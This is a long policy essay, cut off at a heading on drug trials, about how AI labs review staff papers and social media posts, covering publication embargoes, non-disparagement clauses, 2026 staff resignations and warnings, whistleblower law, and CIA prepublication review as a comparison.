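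The embargo covered some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, and DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Delay can also make a correct paper misleading. If a lab held a paper on AI hacking for six months while that ability doubled every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the best models would be

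$$2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$$

times as capable, on the institute's measure, by the time anyone read it.

DeepMind replied in 2025 that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. According to Nolan, the company neither confirmed nor denied the embargo in its reply.

Google is not known to have relaxed the rules since. In August 2026 Nolan was still describing them in their 2025 form, although Dean left Google that month and Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI hiring, suspects that the publication rules have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. In mid-2023 the lab hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Rivals were also offering large cash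 payments and shares in companies about to go public, so these figures can't show how many people left because of the rules.

### OpenAI's economists and its published policy

The best-documented dispute at OpenAI is about economics. WIRED reported in December 2025, largely from anonymous sources, that the company had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham left in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

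Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, it has to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesman denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist.

Kwon's point about a company's duties is reasonable, but it wouldn't help a reviewer decide whether a forecast of job losses is correct. The spokesman's answer doesn't rule out selective publication, since OpenAI could publish more studies than before and still withhold the most pessimistic ones. OpenAI did publish a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day, but readers would also need any unfavourable results to judge what that means for employment.

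Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, left the company in October 2024. Gizmodo quotes him as saying when he left that OpenAI's outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. His work evidently went through several kinds of review, but the remark doesn't show whether any reviewer checked the evidence.

OpenAI has itself published one relevant policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which explains how staff can report misconduct and safety problems. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, calls it the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. For ordinary conduct, OpenAI refers staff to a "Behavior Spec" and employee handbooks, which it did not publish alongside the policy.

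OpenAI lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct and a model that produces misleading outputs as an example of a safety concern, but it gives no example of an employee making a misleading statement about a model. A colleague could probably still report such a statement, because OpenAI welcomes reports of misconduct it hasn't listed. A false post can reach most of its readers in an afternoon, while OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

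Job advertisements give some idea of who writes OpenAI's posts. One, copied on the job board Teal as *Executive Communications Manager*, is for a manager who would run executives' social media accounts, from drafting to publishing, and decide when to stay quiet and when to refer a question upwards. The company wants this manager to understand its products well enough to be credible. Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Social Media Manager, Education & Adoption*, shows that the social media team is part of the communications department. OpenAI has not said publicly which researcher, if any, must approve a technical claim in an executive's post or a launch post.

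### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Carlini also described Anthropic, which he was about to join. After more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff, he understood that Anthropic treats safety work as research and publishes it, but keeps its work on training better models private. His account is on the record, but it relies on what people told him as a recruit, before he had tried to publish anything there. Carlini acknowledged that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. He didn't say who checks the papers.

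Anthropic's most heavily reviewed public document is probably its stock-market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), whose cover lists ten lawyers at two outside firms and four people at the company. The cover also carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate. Anthropic is not known to have explained who, if anyone, reviews an employee's post about a model before it is published.

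Even less is public about Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Meta and Microsoft must publish codes of conduct because they are listed on Nasdaq. Such codes usually tell staff to protect confidential information and to leave speaking for the company to authorised people. None of the three companies is known to have published a rule requiring someone to check an employee's statement about a model against the test results.

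Advice for ordinary companies is more explicit about accuracy. *Corporate Social Media Policies in the AI Age* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes an article by Lenin Lopez of the insurance broker Gallagher. Lopez suggests telling employees that they are responsible for whatever they post, even if AI helped to write it, and that the usual standards of approval, accuracy and record-keeping still apply. AI labs need this advice as much as anyone, because a model asked to make a draft punchier could easily turn "listed as open" into "previously unsolved", the same change an OpenAI vice president made when describing the Erdős problems.

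### The route of a paper and the route of a post

This table shows how a lab might review a researcher's paper about a new model capability and a post about it on the researcher's personal account. No lab has published its full procedure, so the steps for the paper combine the 2020 and 2025 reports about Google, and the steps for the post come partly from OpenAI's job advertisements.

| Stage | Research paper | Post on a personal account |
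|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | On sensitive topics, researchers consult legal, policy and public relations staff | No known review |
| Draft | Co-authors comment, and reviewers look for trade secrets and ask for changes | The author writes it, or communications staff do if the author is an executive |
| Before release | Several people must approve it, and a senior manager may ask for a different tone | No known compulsory reader for ordinary staff |
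| Release | The company can block the paper or impose a six-month wait | Immediate |
| Afterwards | Peer reviewers and other researchers can examine the methods | Readers can object, and the author can delete it |

More people at a lab review a paper before release than a post. Yet readers can find mistakes more easily in a paper, because it contains the methods and results, while a post may contain only the conclusion. The extra review makes sense if its purpose is to protect secrets, because a competitor could learn a lot from a methods section and usually learns little from a capability claim on X. If the purpose were accuracy, a lab would worry at least as much about the post.

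Both attitudes can exist in the same company. Calvin French-Owen, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff until June 2025, described the company as secretive but said it "runs on twitter vibes" (Thubron, *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*).

Labs can also officially launch a model before publishing the evidence for its capabilities. The newsletter Transformer complained that Google spent plenty of time promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro's capabilities before publishing its overdue model card. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert then called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

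### Accuracy or protection?

On the available evidence, the review labs require before publication mainly protects secrets, products and reputation. Google's reviewers changed the tone of one paper, softened criticism of a product in another, and had legal risks removed from a third. DeepMind scientists described delays and withheld results. None of these accounts describes a reviewer correcting a wrong number or asking for a missing comparison.

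Penalties seem to follow the same priorities. OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in 2026 over an alleged breach of trust and defended the decision (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). No lab is known to have dismissed anyone for exaggerating what a model can do.

The record probably makes the imbalance look worse than it is, because a scientist may tell a reporter about a blocked paper but is less likely to mention an arithmetic error that a colleague caught. A missing paper also doesn't prove suppression, since papers take months to write and a lab may give its staff more credit for improving a product. Labs also check some claims without sending them through an approval office. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the invariant subspace proof before release, for example, and OpenAI showed its unit-distance proof to outside mathematicians.

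Those checks also protected the labs' reputations. A company that expects hundreds of mathematicians to read a proof has a selfish reason to get it right. It has less reason to be careful with a claim about an internal model's hacking ability or a forecast of job losses based on private usage data, because few outsiders could show that it was wrong.

### The case for leaving posts alone

Reviewing every post would not be very expensive. If 1,000 employees each posted about a model once a week and each check took 15 minutes, a lab would need 250 hours a week, or about six full-time reviewers. But the reviewers would have to know the experiments, so in practice the lab would either keep interrupting its researchers or give the job to communications staff, who could judge little except the tone.

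Review would also slow corrections. Thomas Bloom could object to OpenAI's Erdős claim at once because he needed nobody's permission. If a lab employee had noticed the mistake first and needed several approvals to point it out, the correction might have appeared after most readers had stopped paying attention.

Employees may also be franker than their company's press office. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, but said the risk from current models was low. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports both statements. A communications manager would probably not have suggested the first statement, and without it investors and the public would have known less about what a senior safety researcher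 believed.

Readers often learn more from the person who did the work. OpenAI's Erdős error came from an executive retelling researchers' results, and sending posts through a communications office would add another retelling.

Speed and candour are good reasons not to have lawyers and press officers review employees' opinions, but weaker reasons to skip a factual check. Hubinger's estimate was his own judgment, so a colleague could only have disagreed with it. The vice president's Erdős post made a factual claim, which a colleague could have corrected without having the power to block the post.

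## Staff warnings and the danger that review silences them

Reviewers can silence staff only if they can block a draft rather than just comment on it. A reviewer with that power can stop a warning as easily as an exaggeration, and the employer usually has more to gain from stopping the warning. An accurate post about a model's dangers may attract regulators, while an exaggerated post about the same model may win customers before anybody corrects it.

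Suppose a lab's staff draft 50 posts that exaggerate what its models can do and 50 accurate warnings. A reviewer who favours the company blocks 40 percent of the exaggerations and 80 percent of the warnings. The public then reads 30 exaggerations and 10 warnings, so a quarter of the posts are accurate, compared with half if nobody had reviewed them. The lab could truthfully say that its reviewer had blocked 20 exaggerations.

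### Promises not to criticise

A lab can also discourage warnings through the contracts its staff sign. Under a non-disparagement clause, an employee promises not to criticise the company. Such a clause can cover opinions and already public facts, whereas a confidentiality clause covers only secrets.

OpenAI's exit terms used to include a non-disparagement clause, and a departing employee who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024, after they became public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, records that Anthropic renounced such clauses in its severance agreements that July. The same month, OpenAI faced complaints that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*,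 OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

These terms can keep people quiet even if the company never sues. Someone whose savings are mostly company shares may decide to say nothing, and outsiders never find out what they would have said.

Google's clause lasts for life. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's contracts with Israel and the Pentagon, then spoke to reporters despite the clause. She had been ready to lose her job, but thought a lawsuit from Google was a different kind of risk. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive told British staff in November that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. The executive promised only not to enforce the clause, so former employees have to trust future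 executives to keep that promise.

Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting the critical book she had published about the company. A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of her agreement with Meta. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

### What the public doesn't hear

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems" (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). They also said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments. If they were right, a lab's own staff are often the only people who can correct a public claim that understates what its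 systems can do.

The signatories wanted staff to be free to raise concerns about risk with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. These requests can conflict, because a test result for an unreleased model may be both a trade secret and the evidence for the warning.

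Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at DeepMind, told TIME that he had "only told half the story" about AI. He thinks tech leaders talk about medical discoveries and economic growth while playing down job losses and inequality. A DeepMind spokesperson disagreed, saying the company had always given a balanced account of risks and benefits. Hunter-Torricke signed a non-disclosure agreement and won't give the details that might settle the matter. TIME also points out that he had a new nonprofit to promote.

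Another former DeepMind communications officer said in 2026 that the lab once had a rule against discussing extinction risk. If so, the rule has lapsed. Fortune (2025) reported on a 145-page DeepMind paper that discusses existential risk, and Fortune (2026) notes that Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief AI readiness officer, signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. A ban on a whole topic is harder to detect than a reviewer who blocks individual posts, because employees who know about the ban won't write about the topic, which leaves no rejected drafts for a journalist to find.

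Most public evidence concerns contracts and forbidden topics. Examples of a reviewer blocking a particular warning about a model are hard to find, which could mean that labs rarely block such warnings or that the blocked authors keep quiet.

### The departures of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards AI that improves itself. He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, but did not call it fake.

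Coxon also accused AI executives of underclaiming, saying that they "express fear privately" but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. Anthropic officially responded that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. This did little to rebut the accusation, because a lab's safeguards can be better than its rivals' and still not be good enough.

Anthropic's staff were more forthcoming. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his personal estimate of the extinction risk and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as intended. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than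 he disagreed. But he did not accept Coxon's suggestion that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training. OpenAI declined to comment, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. A similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million. paddo credits the difference to the current employees who confirmed what Coxon said. This explanation is hard to test, but their replies gave readers better evidence than one departing researcher could.

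On September 14 a former DeepMind researcher also warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out (*Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Daily Maverick, 2026).

The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He left after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He said these failures were growing as the models became more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that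 he wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This may be true, but a company can improve its practices and still launch too quickly. Robinson had been responsible for some of OpenAI's most carefully prepared public documents, and his objection would stand even if every sentence in them were correct, because a launch can be rushed even when its system card is accurate.

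Accuracy review would have suited some of these statements much better than others.

| Statement | Subject | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Capability | Whether test results and trends support it |
| Coxon: executives express more fear in private than to the press | Conduct | Very little without asking people who heard them |
| Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Safeguards | Whether anyone at the company has such a plan |
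| Hubinger: the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10 percent | Forecast of harm | Whether he makes clear that it is his own estimate |
| Robinson: OpenAI's approach guarantees periodic failures | Safeguards and conduct | The record of past incidents |
| Liguori: Google should not supply AI for military use | Conduct | Only the facts about the contracts |

A reviewer could fairly have asked Coxon to replace the word "anything", because no test could establish a claim that broad. Three months later, the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy results made his forecast look somewhat more plausible, though the test had limits.

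No one can determine from test results whether Google should work for the Pentagon. If a lab sends a statement on that kind of question to an "accuracy" reviewer, the reviewer can do little except check a few facts or protect the company.

### Which warnings the law protects

California's SB 53, which also bans some misleading statements by labs, protects whistleblowers who report violations of the act or specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety. Transformer notes that the act defines "employees" more narrowly than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects. Its special protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, when they report to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on the report. Coxon worked on pretraining and published on X, so he probably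 met neither condition.

American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. The Future of Life Institute reports that the National Labor Relations Board found some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal. The law might protect a group of engineers who complain in public that safety testing makes them work every weekend. It would be much less help to a single researcher who posts that a model is more dangerous than the company admits. It also generally excludes supervisors, who may know most about a model's test results.

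The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive covers reports of breaches of EU law, but training a very dangerous model may not break any law. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that public health rules might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover, for example, an AI that is extremely good at persuading people. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but Haykel would still want to know how it defines risk.

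Labs' own policies on staff warnings mostly deal with private reports. OpenAI published its first policy in October 2024. Transformer criticised it for saying little about how OpenAI would protect people who used it, and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI has since expanded the policy, which still lists leaks to the media as misconduct. In late 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish a policy, and neither Alphabet nor Meta would say whether it planned to.

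An internal report can also reach the right person and achieve nothing, even when everyone follows the reporting policy. A former employee writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a proposal related to military uses of AI. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but it had led to nothing by the time Google signed its deal with the Pentagon.

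None of these protections clearly covers an employee who tells the public something true and important about a model when nothing illegal has happened. For example, the statement "our internal model is much better at hacking than the one you can buy" may reveal no violation. The lab could dismiss the employee who wrote it for disclosing confidential information, even if the statement corrected a false impression.

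### Why warnings need checking too

Warnings can be wrong, and a sincere employee may know less than readers assume. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months at most and did not work in safety. Even OpenAI's official 2019 warning about GPT-2 lacked measurements of the danger.

Readers may also mistake an employee's guess for the company's finding. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which marks the view as his own about as clearly as a short post can, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Axios explains that researchers can use a figure of 10 percent as shorthand for great uncertainty. To most other people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

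An employer may benefit from some warnings. AlgorithmWatch argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that talk of future catastrophe made present harms such as discrimination look smaller and let companies present themselves as the only ones able to manage the danger. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that such talk distracts the public from present harms, though politicians may react differently. If AlgorithmWatch is right about the incentive, a company's reviewer might approve a vague warning about superintelligence and block a specific one about a product already on sale.

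The evidence behind a warning can be dangerous. An employee who wants to show that a model can break into widely used software might post the working attack, and criminals could use it before the software's maker fixes the flaw. A reviewer should be able to remove the attack, but has no good reason to remove the statement that the model found one.

### Ways to check a warning without blocking it

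One compromise is to exempt personal opinions from review if the author labels them as such. The label would work better if the author also explained the basis for the opinion. Hubinger, for instance, could have added that his figure was a judgement, not a company calculation. The exemption shouldn't cover every sentence that begins with "I think". "I think our model can't help anyone build a weapon" is still a claim about test results, so a colleague should check it if the lab has data that could disprove it.

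A lab could also limit compulsory review to secrets, much as governments say they do with officials who sign secrecy agreements. The 2024 letter allowed for the protection of trade secrets. But a lab can call almost anything secret, including the existence of an unreleased model. It would help to have a short written list of what counts as secret, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, customer data and working attacks. The reviewer would have to name the item on the list and suggest wording that keeps the warning.

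Review also needs a deadline, because a reviewer who never answers can block a post without giving a reason. If the lab hasn't objected within, say, two working days, the author could publish. A reviewer might get longer if the post describes an unfixed software flaw, but only until the fix is available. Corrections of false posts could skip review if they relied only on public information.

An author who disagrees with the reviewer should be able to appeal to someone outside management. The 2024 letter named boards, regulators and independent organisations as places to take concerns, and any of them could hear an appeal. Directors can easily see confidential evidence, but they have a duty to the company. An independent organisation would have less reason to protect the share price, but the lab would have to give it access to that evidence.

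Karl Koch, who founded the whistleblowing group AIWI, wants labs to publish statistics on how staff use their internal reporting channels and what happens to the reports. Labs could publish similar statistics on review, with separate counts of the boasts and the warnings that reviewers changed or refused. If a lab refused 40 warnings and one boast in a year, outsiders would have good reason to ask what its reviewers were checking for.

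## Prepublication review of government employees

Since its founding in 1947, the CIA has generally barred its staff from publishing manuscripts without its consent. Every American intelligence agency now requires at least some former employees to submit their writing for review, and the agencies' written rules mostly limit this review to secrets. Review is often slow, and critics call it unfair. But the agencies have published much more about their rules than frontier labs have, and courts have ruled on what the agencies may do.

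### From secrecy agreement to decision

Everyone who joins the CIA signs a secrecy agreement that binds them for life. The CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board* lists what they must submit for review, which includes anything they want to make public that mentions the agency or intelligence work, or that concerns a subject on which they had access to classified information. Novels, speeches, blogs and tattoos count, though writing about gardening or wine usually doesn't. Authors need approval before they show a draft to a publisher, a co-author or their family.

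The draft goes to a review board with members from each of the CIA's directorates. According to Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*, the board's small staff works out which directorates and outside agencies the text affects, asks them for comments, and does its own research into what is classified.

When a former CIA employee submits a text, the agency's review board checks only for classified information. While chairing the board, Hedley wrote in *Secrets, Free Speech, and Fig Leaves* that it cannot refuse permission solely because a text is embarrassing, critical "or inaccurate".

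The CIA also reviews current employees' work for "appropriateness", a test that is closer to message control. Rebecca H. (2016) explains in *The "Right to Write" in the Information Age* that the agency can block work that could impair how employees do their jobs, interfere with the agency's functions or harm foreign relations.

The CIA's regulation sets a general limit of 30 days but allows more time for long or complicated texts. Under internal CIA guidance, authors should allow at least 30 working days, and the board warns on its public page that a manuscript may take months.

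If the board objects to a passage, the author can negotiate. Reviewers may accept vaguer wording, such as naming a region instead of a country. An author who still disagrees can appeal within the agency and then go to court. An author who publishes without approval can lose their earnings from the work, and one who reveals classified information can be prosecuted.

Other agencies follow similar steps with different rules. Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, a federal appeals court ruling, sets out four of them:

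| Agency | What staff must submit | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA or intelligence, or a subject on which they had classified access | 30 days |
| Defense Department | Official information about military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern to the department | 10 working days for articles, 30 for books |
| National Security Agency | Anything they aren't sure is unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
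| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |

The FBI's *28 CFR 17.18 Prepublication Review* gives reviewers 30 working days to reply and allows 15 days for an appeal. It also forbids them to delete unclassified statements for being embarrassing or critical. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* commits the agency to offering clarification or alternative wording when it finds a problem, and gives authors 60 business days to appeal.

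### Three court cases

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969. In March 1972 he sent an article about his experiences to *Esquire* and six other publishers, and the government went to court the next month to make him submit his writing for review. In *United States v. Marchetti*, Haynsworth (1972) upheld Marchetti's secrecy agreement but limited what the CIA could do with it. The agency could block only information that was classified and not already public, and had to answer within 30 days. Marchetti could challenge a refusal in court, but would have to bring the case himself.

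The court would then ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public. It would not ask whether the information deserved to be secret, because a detail that looks trivial to a judge may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context. One of the three judges disagreed and thought courts should be able to overturn an arbitrary classification.

Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government did not allege that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a Supreme Court majority nevertheless let the government take his profits through a "constructive trust", which treats a person's gains as belonging to the party they wronged. Snepp had already received about $60,000 in advances.

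The majority reasoned that Snepp had broken his promise by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. It held that an officer who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that only the agency would recognise as important. The CIA's director had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency and that foreign intelligence services doubted it could keep their secrets. Three justices dissented, arguing that the agreement existed to protect secrets and that Snepp hadn't revealed any.

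The majority added that if Snepp had submitted the book and the two sides had failed to agree on deletions, the CIA would have had to ask a court to stop publication. This seems more favorable to authors than *Marchetti*, which left it to the author to go to court.

In 2019 five former employees of the intelligence agencies and the military challenged the whole system, arguing that the rules were too broad and vague and had no firm deadlines. The appeals court rejected all their arguments. Judge Niemeyer compared review to a funnel because authors must submit a lot of material but reviewers may remove only what is classified or otherwise sensitive. He thought that target times were sufficient, and that a few slow reviews of books did not make the whole system unconstitutional. He accepted that the rules had plausibly deterred the five from writing some things, which was enough to let them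 sue. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022.

### Delays and uneven decisions

Most of the available figures come from CIA documents and from people who were unhappy with the process. *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (Goodman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019), the complaint that began the case, cites both. The CIA received 43 submissions in 1977 and more than 8,400 in 2015, including about 3,400 manuscripts. The average review took 13 days in 1983. A draft report by the CIA's inspector general later projected that reviewing a book would take more than a year.

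Four of the five plaintiffs had submitted books, and they waited three, six, seven and eleven months. DeepMind reportedly holds back certain papers for six months. People who sue have probably had worse experiences than most. Melvin Goodman, who waited eleven months, said the CIA had typically reviewed his earlier books in under two months. Short texts can take a long time too. Michael Richter, a former intelligence official, waited more than seven months for the Defense Department to decide an appeal about a single sentence.

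Reviewers also contradict one another. The Army cleared a memoir by Anthony Shaffer, a former reserve officer, with modest changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency then saw a copy, consulted other agencies and decided that about 250 passages had to be removed, including the fact that "sig int" means signals intelligence. Rebecca H. interviewed authors who had resubmitted text that the CIA had already cleared, which its review board then redacted. The board had no complete searchable archive of its past decisions, so reviewers could not easily check what they had approved. The board also allowed very little when Porter Goss ran the CIA, and much more under George Tenet, Michael Hayden and Leon Panetta.

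Authors who contest cuts can recover much of their text. The government demanded 339 deletions from a book Marchetti co-wrote but settled for 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The historian Richard Immerman appealed and got back about 80 percent of what reviewers had cut. Reviewers probably cut too much at first, although the agencies may instead have given up some defensible deletions to avoid a fight. Many authors will not appeal, however. Timothy Edgar disagreed with some of the cuts to his book but accepted them because he didn't want to delay publication or annoy people who would review his next one.

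Critics of the CIA complain that its reviewers treat them worse than its supporters. Authors who condemned its torture of prisoners said that reviewers had cut their books heavily, while former officials who defended the same policies had published similar information. The CIA began an internal investigation of this in 2012 and had not released the findings by 2019. The agency has also exempted some authors from review because of their record of compliance. The ACLU of D.C. suspected favouritism and sought their names, but in November 2021 a court let the CIA withhold them. Outsiders would need the uncut drafts of books by both critics and supporters to test the complaint properly.

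In 2017, congressional committees asked for one policy across the intelligence agencies to produce "timely, reasoned, and impartial decisions". Unredacted's *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) still called for new rules.

### John Bolton's book

John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted a manuscript of more than 500 pages on December 30, 2019. Ellen Knight, the career official in charge of reviews at the National Security Council, found classified information throughout. Her lawyer describes what happened next in a letter to both sides in the later court case, *United States v. John Bolton* (Wainstein 2020).

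Knight and a colleague spent hundreds of hours over four months checking hundreds of passages against the public record. Knight met Bolton four times, for 14 hours in total, and showed him how to revise the manuscript to remove classified information. By April 27 she was satisfied that none remained. An expert who had not worked on the manuscript then read it and agreed.

On April 28 Knight told the council's lawyers that she was ready to clear the book, and they told her to wait. Bolton asked for his clearance letter about six times in the next nine days and learned only that the process was "ongoing". In May and early June, without Knight's knowledge, a political appointee named Michael Ellis reviewed the manuscript again. He marked hundreds of passages as classified and finished on June 9, the day before he received his training in classification.

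Knight thought Ellis had done the wrong kind of review, and Wainstein gives an example to explain the difference. Suppose the president meets a foreign leader, and staff record the conversation in a top-secret memo. The press secretary then tells reporters the general topics. A former official may now write about those topics, because the government has disclosed them, but usually not about the details. In Knight's view, Ellis would have treated the topics as secret too because they appeared in the memo. Ellis had also marked some of Bolton's opinions, although an author may publish his own perspective even if it is "slanted or factually incorrect".

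The Justice Department disputed Knight's account (The Washington Times, 2020), and her lawyer conceded that Ellis might have found some passages that deserved another look.

Bolton published the book in June without the letter. ClickOnDetroit's *Former staffer* notes that this worried the judge and that the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation. The government also sued for Bolton's royalties. It argued, much as in Snepp's case, that he had broken his promise to wait, so it didn't matter whether the White House had acted in good faith. The department dropped the suit in June 2021, under a new president.

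An official can hold up a book by doing nothing if the agency can miss its deadline without consequences and the author loses the profits by publishing without approval. Letting authors publish once the deadline passes would solve this, but it would have been risky with Bolton's first draft, which Knight herself found full of secrets. A safer rule would require the reviewer to identify the remaining problem passages by the deadline and would let the author publish everything else.

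### What an AI lab could borrow

A reviewer following the CIA's rules for former staff would have approved the OpenAI vice president's false post about Erdős problems, because it contained no secrets. This gap exists for good reason, since an agency that could block inaccurate statements about itself would get to decide what was accurate, and its critics would probably suffer most. But readers may not realise that an approved book can be wrong. Rebecca H.'s article appeared in a CIA journal with a notice that the government does not endorse its factual statements. A lab that reviews posts only for secrets should add a similar notice.

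Reviewing for secrets can even make a claim harder to check. The CIA tells staff to replace budget and personnel numbers in their résumés with words such as "hundreds" or "several". If a lab treated test results this way, "12 successes in 12 attempts at a median cost of $168" might become "several successes at modest cost", and readers could no longer tell how capable the model was.

This kind of review suits hazardous technical detail much better than it suits exaggerated capability claims. A reviewer can see that a draft includes a working attack on some software without judging whether its author exaggerates the model's general ability. CIA reviewers also look for the "mosaic effect", in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal a secret together. At a lab, someone who reads many drafts might notice that two posts together explain an attack that neither describes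 in full.

Niemeyer points out that a former official who repeats a news report may confirm it. Similarly, a lab employee who confirms a rumour about an unreleased model tells competitors something new.

A lab could copy the written standard and the right to appeal, and replace the target time with a binding deadline of a few days, as for staff warnings. It could also give a reason for each deletion, which Goodman and colleagues say the agencies generally don't do, and keep a searchable record of what it has approved. It should say who makes the final decision, so that an executive can't order a second review in secret.

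The lifelong duty to submit drafts would be much harder to justify at a lab. A foreign agent may be in danger for decades if someone reveals their name, while most details of a model lose their commercial value within a few years. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, but a lab can forbid staff to publish them and doesn't need to review everything else they write for the rest of their lives. Labs also can't assume that a court would give them a former employee's book profits. The Supreme Court based its decision in Snepp's case partly on the CIA director's legal duty to protect intelligence sources, and said that the private law on agreements not to compete had no bearing on the case.

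The protections for authors in *Marchetti* don't automatically apply at private labs, because they come from the First Amendment, which restricts the government but not private companies. A lab could therefore require staff to submit drafts, as the CIA does, without adopting the 30-day limit, the exemption for public information or the right to go to court. Its staff would have only the protections in their contracts, the lab's policy or other laws.

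## Registration and disclosure of drug-trial results

Drug law in the United States applies earlier than the CIA's review, which begins after an author has decided what to put in a text. To stop companies from publishing only the trials that went well, the law requires them to register a trial in a public database and name the main outcome they will measure before the results exist. They must then report that outcome by a deadline, whether or not the drug worked. They may not promote the drug as safe or effective until it is approved.

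### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

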